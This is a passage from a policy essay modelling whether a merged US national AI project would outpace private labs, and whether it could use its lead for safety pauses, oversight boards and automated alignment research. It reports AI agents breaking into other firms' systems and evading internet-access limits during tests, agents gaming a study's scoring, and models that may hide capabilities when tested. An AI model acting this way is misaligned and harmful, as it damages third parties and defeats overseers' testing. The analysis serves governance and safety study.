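Losing researchers or waiting for approvals would lower s further. Sharing discoveries could raise it, perhaps above 1. A project with s = 1.2 would eventually overtake the companies even after a bad start. With g = 0.5 and a full year of delay, overtaking them would take 3.5 years.

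The formula overstates the delay if the labs keep training models during the merger, because six months at half speed sets them back about three months, not six. It also assumes that private labs would progress at a steady pace. If AI systems begin to speed up research sharply, whichever side has the better systems at that point could pull further ahead.

### Why the distance to the goal matters

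People who want a national project usually have a particular capability in mind (here called the decisive capability), such as AI that can do AI research without human help. The table shows how long after the takeover a project with g = 1, d = 0.5 and s = 0.8 would reach it.

| Companies would reach it after | Project reaches it after | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months later |
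| 1 year | 6 months | 6 months earlier |
| 2 years | 1 year 9 months | 3 months earlier |
| 3 years | 3 years | None |
| 5 years | 5 years 6 months | 6 months later |

A government takeover helps most when the decisive capability is about a year away. If it comes in the last few months, it disrupts people who were about to finish, while the slower pace that follows a takeover five years ahead has time to cancel out the gain.

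Aschenbrenner expects AI to be rapidly improving itself by 2028 or 2029 and to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, by 2030. If he is right, a project that began in January 2027 with these numbers would probably reach rapid self-improvement before the companies do, and superintelligence at about the same time or slightly later. With s = 0.5, it would probably reach both later than the companies.

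Nobody can predict the date of the decisive capability well enough to time a takeover to within a year. Aschenbrenner would rather start early because he thinks the government needs a couple of years to improve security and build a working merged lab. If research stopped for that long, the project would never make up the loss at any s below 1. But officials could do much of the preparation while the companies kept working, such as vetting researchers, building secure sites, and negotiating contracts that take effect only if a merger goes ahead. This would shorten d without committing anyone to a slower pace, and it would still be useful if the merger never happened.

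### Which forms of control favor speed?

All three numbers vary with the form of control. The values below are rough judgments, with g between 0.5 and 1 for any form that merges the labs.

| Form of control | g | d | s | Compared with the private pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contracts or passive shares | 0 | 0 | 1 | About the same |
| Priority ratings for power equipment | Up to 0.2 | 0 | 1 | Slightly ahead for a while |
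| Golden share or licensing | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | Behind from the start |
| Willing merger, exempt from most purchasing rules | 0.5–1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | Ahead until year 1.5–4 |
| Merger that moves research onto classified systems | 0.5–1 | 0.75 | 0.7 | Never ahead, or ahead until year 1.6 |
| Contested takeover with full ownership | 0.5–1 | 1.25 | 0.6 | Never ahead |

Priority ratings have the smallest downside of the forms of government control that add speed, because they don't interfere with the labs. Their gain is also small. Even 10 GW of early power would add only about two months of overall progress, and the advantage would end when the companies' own sites opened.

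A willing merger could gain more, but only if its contracts were more like the Manhattan Project's than those of an ordinary Pentagon program. The assumed three-month delay is optimistic. Even Google's two labs took eight months after their merger to release a big model, and the companies in Japan's VLSI project spent half a year arguing about a site.

Secrecy could turn the gain into a loss, because moving research onto classified systems raises d and lowers s. This is the hardest trade-off for anyone who wants a national project mainly to keep secrets from China, since the security measures are also likely to slow the project.

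A contested takeover would be slowest. If a judge froze it, the companies could legally continue, but investors would have little reason to pay for data centers that the government might soon own, and researchers would have good reason to look for other jobs. Even before the government gained any chips, the labs could therefore be progressing more slowly than if they had been left in private hands.

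## Would a national project spend its lead on safety?

A merged American project might reach powerful AI some months before the companies would have. Some people who worry about AI's dangers want it to quickly build AI about as capable as people, then stop and use its lead to make such systems safe before anyone builds smarter ones.

### The argument for a bigger lead

A national project could speed up AI development at first and still approach the dangerous stage more slowly. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson set out the argument for this in a Forethought research note, though they doubt the conclusion. They place the dangerous stage between human-level AI and superintelligence. Today, OpenAI can't stop for six months because Anthropic or Google would pass it. If all three belonged to one project, only China could catch up, and pooling their chips would extend the project's lead over China.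 The project could then stop for as long as its lead lasted without losing first place.

Extra time for safety research may be worth more once models are more capable. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from the ways today's models misbehave, and he believes that "an extra year or two" of such work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

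Ending the race between American companies might help less than it seems. Teams inside a merged project would still compete for chips and credit, and the government could restrain separate companies by regulating them. Competition also leads companies to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. A merger would weaken these incentives.

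### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. It has four assumptions:

- Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ (mu).
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
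- A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When μ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more skillful one.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1-in-n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1-in-n cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

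s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the answer is above 1, they take every precaution.

The table applies the formulas to a race between five American developers and one Chinese developer, and to a race between a merged American project and China. Both μ and e are 1.

| Teams | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
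| 6 | 83% | 86% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. They found an exception when skill matters much more than recklessness and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The model also gives a simple rule for how a lead affects safety. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The second-placed team could win only if its safety level were below the leader's by more than the lead, and the extra risk wouldn't be worth it. Suppose that OpenAI is 0.1 ahead of Anthropic and 0.4 ahead of China, with enmity at 1. On its own, OpenAI would choose a safety level of only 10%. If it merged with Anthropic, its nearest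 rival would be China and its safety level would rise to 40%, even if the merger didn't speed up anyone's research.

A national project might not reduce the risk, because it could leave fewer teams with more enmity between them. In the table's first column, the risk depends on e × n, so cutting the teams from six to two makes no difference if enmity triples. The risk is 44% with six teams and e = 0.3, and also 44% with two teams and e = 0.9. Enmity could rise that much, because OpenAI would presumably rather lose to Google than the United States would to China. The paper gives every team the same enmity, so it doesn't cover the case where friendly rivals merge and only the hostile one is left.

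The model also assumes that a team taking every precaution runs no risk, but nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe at any speed. Each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, so none can race first and pause later, which is the plan behind building a bigger lead.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Recent estimates of the American lead over China are close to Epoch AI's January estimate of seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at about six to seven months. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

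With the last section's values for a willing merger, a national project would be one to seven months ahead of the private pace after a year. Added to a seven-month gap, that gives a lead over China of eight to 14 months, if China carries on as before. Even with a 14-month lead, the project would have to use nearly all of it to get one extra year, the low end of Amodei's extra year or two.

But a one-month pause may shrink the American lead by less than a month, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. They also copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy similar training data more cheaply, and pick up ideas from blog posts, gossip and possibly spies. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American developers. If American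 companies held back each new model for six months of tests, Chinese companies would go roughly six months without new ones to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

Using less compute may also cost less than people expect. If American companies gave up half of their compute, the loss would equal six months of growth at the recent fourfold rate. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, it falls to

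12 × log 2 ÷ log 12 ≈ 3.3 months of overall progress

The true cost would be somewhat higher, because the companies would also run fewer experiments and so find fewer new methods.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow its companies down by regulation and probably stay ahead, even without an agreement with China. The estimate of how much Chinese developers depend on American ones is rough, and this dependence would shrink as Chinese developers got better at their own research. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the government could regulate the companies instead of merging them and still get much of the time for safety work that a merger is meant to provide.

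### What China might do

Merging American AI developers could lead China to merge its own. Hadshar and Davidson point out that China might do this faster and more efficiently, in which case the American lead would stay the same or shrink. There is some reason to doubt this, since Chinese government pressure to use domestic chips seems to have delayed DeepSeek. But China has less compute than the United States, and that compute is spread across several companies, so pooling it could help.

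China could also steal the finished model. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend than several companies do, and more money and government help to defend them. But it would be a more tempting target, and attacks might begin before its defenses were ready. Hadshar and Davidson can't tell whether a single project would be more secure overall. They think it would do more to stop ordinary criminals and weaker states than to stop China, which has the skill to keep trying.

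Pausing makes theft more likely, because the project would be keeping a very valuable model in its data centers for months. Suppose that the chance of a successful theft is 3% a month. Over a 12-month pause it is

1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 31%

A thief who copied the model on the last day of the pause would wipe out the lead, however long it had been. The safety research would still be useful, but China might not have it or might choose not to use it.

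A blockade of Taiwan would harm the project less during a pause, because pausing requires no new chips, but the project could not count on growing quickly again afterward.

### *The Manhattan Trap*

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for racing China to superintelligence are also reasons to expect the race to end badly. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a military advantage decisive enough to overcome another country's nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and derives three dangers from them.

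The most immediate danger is war. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have good reason to attack data centers or chip factories first. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. The United States could avoid this only under one of three conditions:

- China doesn't realize what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no need to.
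- The project stays secret. Its power use, construction and suppliers would probably give it away.
- China thinks it can win. But then the race is close, and the project has no time to spare for safety.

China would have most reason to forcibly end a lead that was long enough to allow a pause, which is a serious problem for the argument that a national project could spend its lead on safety.

The project could also lose control of its AI. Rivals could match a gradual improvement, so a decisive advantage would probably need a sudden jump in capability, which would give researchers the least time to develop controls. If the AI did obey, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, and could use it to stage a coup. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more harm than good because of the risk of a coup, though they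 are very unsure.

Katzke and Futerman don't think the race is inevitable. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as it believes the other will. In their example, both countries get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States should do the same when

10p > 2p + (1 − p), which means p > 1/9, or about 11%

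That threshold is low because of the numbers in the example. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be above 50%. If it were worth more than 10, each side would do better to race whatever the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a cautious government could still choose to race. Suppose it sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China will build it otherwise. If it considers both outcomes equally terrible, it will go ahead. An agreement with China would change its mind only if it reduced the risk of China building superintelligence from 20% to below 10%.

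One reply is that the United States and China are already racing through their companies, and neither has attacked the other. China has tolerated an American lead of several months and limits on the chips it can buy. This is reassuring about ordinary competition, but no AI system has yet come close to threatening China's nuclear weapons. A national project that set out to win would also be a much clearer threat than a commercial company such as OpenAI.

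Another reply is that China wouldn't attack American data centers because doing so could start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman answer that China might expect a limited attack to stay limited. They cite a war game in which players who were falling behind regularly turned to military conflict. But players don't have cities to lose, so the game is weak evidence of what China would do.

Their case for an agreement also has a weakness. They say inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but OpenAI uses the same kinds of chips to serve customers, run experiments and train new models. Inspectors who found a huge data center would still need to know what it was computing.

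The most effective reply to Katzke and Futerman is to reject the assumption that AI will give one country a decisive advantage. If AI's military value grows gradually, China has less reason to attack, and a project can aim to protect American models and make them safe without trying to dominate anyone. But the United States would also have less reason to hurry, which removes part of the case for a merger.

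Even a successful pause has to end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticizes Leopold Aschenbrenner for seeming to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost. If the United States can do neither, China will reach the same dangerous stage a few months later, and the pause will have made only the American system safer unless the project shares its safety methods with China.

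### How companies slowed down in 2026

The events of 2026 test whether competing companies can pause without a merger. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Google, Meta and Anthropic disclosed that their models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

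OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It reported a broader pause in late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
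|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wider release of Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Most other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | From September, until it was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Canceled in September |
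| Anthropic | Main training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | Use of new frontier models to develop more capable ones | 14 days per model |

Anthropic said no accident or security breach had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models and that Amodei promised to extend the training delay if he was not satisfied by January.

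The 14-day wait is meant to give researchers time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He also wants independent tests, evaluators inside the companies, and power for regulators to block training. He still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first.

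OpenAI responded within hours. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI also published figures on how much better its models had become at predicting text and urged its rivals to do the same, so that everyone could see the pace of progress. In *Racing to the Precipice*, this kind of openness makes a race more dangerous. But companies that want to slow down together need it to tell whether the others have slowed down too.

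These six weeks of pauses equal 12–23% of a lead of six to 12 months. The actual loss was less than that, because Anthropic's smaller research projects continued. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a week's delay now means losing more progress than it used to.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, doubts that Anthropic gave up much by delaying training. Nobody outside the company can check when it planned to start or when it will begin. It announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, and it had released new models as recently as 9 November. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock then. However, Anthropic had already told investors in an October document that it was delaying training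 by more than a month. A false statement there could have brought legal trouble, so the delay is probably real.

OpenAI's canceled release didn't keep it out of the market for long either. By late November it had released the next version, Astra 6.2.

Competing companies have paused, but so far only for weeks or a few months at a time, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. A national project could in principle pause for longer, because no American rival would overtake it, but whether it did would depend on the officials in charge.

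### Who would decide to stop?

President Trump has rejected a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump's reply to Amodei's September essay: "whoever wins AI wins". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all supported Amodei. In late 2026, then, the president was refusing limits that the companies had asked for, although the case for a national project usually assumes that companies are reckless and the state would be more careful. If Trump had controlled OpenAI that autumn, he might have pressed it to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

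China didn't welcome the idea of a slowdown either. Alberto reports that Chinese leaders called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments did agree in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but doesn't commit either side to stopping anything.

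Even a more cautious president could find a national project hard to pause. Hadshar and Davidson warn that if the government merges the companies to beat China, stopping near the end will look like surrender. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's defeat because its leaders could still use the bomb against Japan. The leaders of a national AI project would probably find new uses for its product too.

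Voters would mostly support a pause. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that favors slowing AI down, reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and only 2% think it is advancing too slowly. But these polls were about rules in general, and people might answer differently if a president told them that China was two months behind.

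The new Congress will be more willing to act, but probably not strong enough to overrule Trump.

| Chamber | Democratic seats | Votes to override a veto | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | At least 250 | 290 | Up to 40 |
| Senate | 56 | 67 | 11 |

An ordinary bill would need only four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, the Senate's usual delaying tactic, and several Republicans already want tougher AI laws. 80,000 Hours expects that an AI bill could get those four votes, but thinks Congress would override a veto only after another shock at least as serious as the Hugging Face attack. Until then, Congress can question company staff under oath, delay nominations, and add AI rules to the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

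### Rules for stopping a national project

The government could instead decide in advance when its project must stop. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes detailed rules for this. She thinks pauses will probably be necessary, because researchers may be able to train very advanced models before they can show that the models are safe. Unlike today's companies, a merged project could set a single danger threshold for the whole country without worrying that the least careful company would ignore it and pull ahead.

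Under her plan, any member of the technical staff could call for a halt to a training run if they suspected serious and immediate danger. A designated colleague would stop the run, and the person who asked for the halt would have to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams within about an hour. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people. Toyota similarly lets any factory worker stop the production line. The president could also halt training at once, for example during a crisis with China.

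The project would also have to stop at fixed checkpoints:

- before it starts training a model
- after the main training, before refining the model
- before its own researchers use the model
- before the model gets access to more data, computers or other systems

At each checkpoint, the staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of a civilian board of technical experts approved the case. Nuclear regulators similarly require a company that wants to build a reactor to show that it expects a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

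Nobody can calculate such a figure for AI. The board would have to rely on tests, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a model may recognize a test and hide what it can do. Board members would also know how far behind China was. They might refuse a 5% risk of disaster in calm times but accept it if intelligence agencies reported that China was a month away. She suggests having a separate team estimate the risk, so that the people who want to go ahead don't produce the estimate, and keeping strategic questions away from the board as far as possible.

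The board would need a way to make the project obey it. On the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the civilian committee on how to use the bomb, but the committee didn't have to follow their advice. Many other scientists on the project opposed dropping the bomb on Japan but could only sign petitions. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants Congress to give her board legal power to block the training and internal use of AI systems. She bases the board partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

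Legal independence may not protect such a board from the president. In 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the AI project, but a president could dismiss that official too.

A merged project would also be harder for outsiders to check than separate companies. Competitors have the skill and motive to expose one another's failures, but a merged project would have no US competitors. Secrecy would limit what journalists and most members of Congress could learn. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A classified project would have stronger reasons to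 restrict access.

The staff might be the best safeguard. Training a frontier model takes hundreds of skilled people, and a president who dismissed the board would still need them to keep working. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers and a formal way for employees to challenge unsafe decisions through a representative who keeps their names secret. This safeguard would weaken as AI systems took over more of the research, because a project that needs fewer people can more easily ignore the ones who object.

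Congress would have the most influence before the project began. It could write the board's powers into the same law that paid for the merger, and release the money as the project passed each checkpoint. A president who wanted the project would then have to accept the rules to get it started. If he instead used emergency powers to take over the companies and paid for the work from their sales, Congress would have to impose the rules afterward, over his veto.

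## Would bureaucracy slow safety work as much as capability work?

Even if nobody ordered a national project to stop, it might leave more time for safety work just by being slow. But the same hiring rules, clearances and approvals would also hold up the people doing that work. The outcome depends on the ratio of two speeds. Set both speeds to 1 at the private pace, and count a year of safety research at that speed as one unit. By the time a dangerous capability arrives,

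units of safety work = years of capability work left × safety speed ÷ capability speed

The table assumes that the companies would need two years to reach the capability.

| Case | Capability speed | Safety speed | Years until capability | Units of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies carry on | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bureaucracy hits safety harder | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Bureaucracy hits capability harder | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
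| Fast project that favors safety | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

In the second case, the project takes twice as long as the companies and still completes less safety work. In the last case, it finishes about five months before the companies and completes more safety work than they do.

A slower project would give people outside it more time to repair security flaws, pass laws and set up new bodies. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Britain's October budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate rogue AI agents, Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports. If outsiders add half a unit of protection a year, the total in the second case rises to 1.6 + 2 = 3.6 units, compared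 with 2 + 1 = 3 if the companies carry on.

Delay gives rivals more time too. If a foreign developer is due in year three, the project in the second case will have done only 1.2 units of its own work by then and outsiders 1.5, for a total of 2.7. That is less than if the companies had carried on, and the rival may ignore the project's findings. Rivals may also be catching up in hacking, where defenders most need the time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent Chinese models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

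### Where the delays fall

Government safety testing depends mostly on people, whereas capability research also needs a great deal of compute. The Institute for Progress has drawn up a budget for a well-equipped US testing office in which compute costs only 8% as much as staff and overhead. Testing is only part of safety work, but this difference suggests that safety work would suffer more from slow hiring and capability work more from late deliveries of chips and turbines.

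Slow government hiring would mainly hurt teams that still had to grow, probably including the safety teams, because a merged project would start with the companies' capability researchers already at work. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the UK Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*. Managers could avoid some of the delay by reassigning people, as Anthropic did during its training pause.

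New employees in both safety and capability work would wait months for a clearance, but safety research relies more on people who would never join the project. The AI Security Institute says its Alignment Project funds 60 outside research projects. A university researcher with one of those grants could not study a classified model without a clearance.

When chips are short, safety experiments are likely to get less computing time, because a manager with a deadline can postpone them without delaying the next model. A committee that reviews every request for computing time would slow short experiments proportionally more than long training runs. A one-week wait makes a one-day experiment take eight times as long, but adds only 7% to a 100-day training run. Capability researchers run small experiments too, so this delay would affect both groups.

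The people who train a new model can use it at once, but testers in another office need permission. IFP reports that the agency responsible for defending America's critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. AISI had access and published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Safety staff inside the project could start as early as the capability staff, though they would be less independent than outside testers.

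Secrecy harms safety work more than capability work, because a safety claim needs an independent check, while a capability team can see for itself whether its model improved. The June 2026 executive order called for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) explains that the order also let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Classification may keep attack methods away from criminals, but it also stops outside experts from pointing out that a test is too easy.

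Requiring approval before a model is used is the delay most likely to help safety. Suppose four more models come before the dangerous one, and the project must hold each for 60 days before using it to build the next. This delays capability work by up to eight months. If the safety team can study each model during the wait, it keeps working at full speed and finishes about 2.7 units of work instead of 2. If the rule also bars the safety team from using the new model, it can work only on older models during the wait.

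An approval also has to depend on what the testers find. In 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models with export controls, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the government's testing office had only a minor role, and the block on Anthropic resulted from a struggle for influence among the president's advisers.

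Urgent warnings can bypass committees. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to get critical messages to the president. In its first year, that system cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do much the same job. Both test frontier models, and neither can make a company act on what it finds. The British figures come mainly from AISI, and the American ones from IFP and Transformer.

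| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 200 | Less than a third as many |
| Annual funding | £66 million (about $88 million) | About $15 million, including a loan |
| Access to models | Several frontier models before release | Some, under voluntary agreements |
| Test reports | Still publishing | Stopped in June 2026 |
| Flaws credited to it in the safety reports for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | Several | None |

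AISI also has priority access to public computing programs worth more than £1.5 billion.

The British government got these results partly by relaxing its own rules. In 2024 AISI asked the Civil Service Commission for help because open competition was too slow to hire the people it wanted. The Commission let it hire a small number of specialists without open competition if they passed several technical and behavioral interviews. The Commission monitored these appointments and then raised the limit. AISI also advertises research jobs with a technical allowance on top of the base salary, outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff.

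Another AI unit in the same department did much worse. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds tools for the civil service, spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025. The department mainly blamed recruitment delays, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025). AISI's mission may also have attracted more applicants, so the hiring rules might not explain the whole difference.

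CAISI's main problem is a lack of money, not the quality of its staff, who include Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wants to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. IFP estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. Matching Britain's spending as a share of the national budget would take $850 million. Britain announced another £120 million for AISI in October.

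CAISI has also had trouble with the White House, which removed the center's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By October the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the White House was planning to take three of its senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports critics' fears that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more influence and money.

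CAISI kept testing models through all this, but outsiders can no longer use its results. Its troubles didn't slow the companies' research, so in terms of the formula, the government lowered the safety speed and left the capability speed at 1. AISI is evidence that a government can keep safety work moving quickly by making exceptions for it. Neither institute has had to share chips or managers with a team trying to build AGI, so both are incomplete guides to what would happen inside a national project.

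### Automating safety research

Hiring and clearances would matter less if AI systems did the safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether they could, at Anthropic in August. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery and obeying a harmful request in disguise. For each one, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behavior out of a small open model.

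The agents started from a survey of earlier research. Each then proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, received a score, and tried again for up to 48 hours. They shared their results on a forum. The score was the part of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% on a test had closed half the gap to 100%. Each behavior had three to five tests, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

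For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the behaviors.

- The agents' top method for each of the ten behaviors also improved the model's score on a hidden test.
- The agents beat the best human idea on all seven behaviors, after an average of 6.4 hours.
- For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic.
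- Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips that trained the models, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Some agents also cheated. A monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, most of them agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported, but the monitor might have missed more determined cheating.

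A smaller experiment was closer to what a national project would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. The early version's score on a simulated audit rose to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training. But Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its methods, so the 65% may overstate how well they worked.

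Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the shared forum, the agents closed 17% of the gap on flattery instead of 23%. Without the survey of earlier research, they closed 21% instead of 29%. Cutting off internet access made no detectable difference. Each comparison rests on a single run, but the results suggest that a secure network with no outside connection might do little harm to automated safety work, and that rules that kept teams from seeing one another's results would do more harm.

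The study provides little evidence about dangers that nobody has learned to measure. In a September 2026 review of the incidents in which its models broke into other companies' systems, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect such severe misbehavior. Some failures may also appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that automation will speed up capability research more than safety research. If it tripled the speed of capability research but only doubled the speed of safety research, the two units in the first example would fall to 2 × 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3.

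### If safety depends on chips

Suppose that both kinds of research combine people and chips like this:

speed = (speed of people)^w × (amount of compute)^(1 − w)

The exponent w represents how much the work depends on people. Nobody has measured it, so the values here are only illustrative: 0.3 for capability research, and 0.8 for safety research now, falling to 0.3 if AI systems take over most safety research. The table shows how many units of safety work are done before the arrival of a capability that is two years away at the private pace.

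| Effect of bureaucracy | Safety depends on people (w = 0.8) | Safety depends on chips (w = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| People work at half speed | 1.4 | 2 |
| Compute is cut by half | 2.8 | 2 |

Automation would protect safety work from slow hiring, but it would also remove the advantage safety has when chips are scarce. The split of compute would then matter much more. Doubling the safety team's compute, with everything else at the private pace, would produce about 2.3 units when safety depends on people and 3.2 when it depends on chips.

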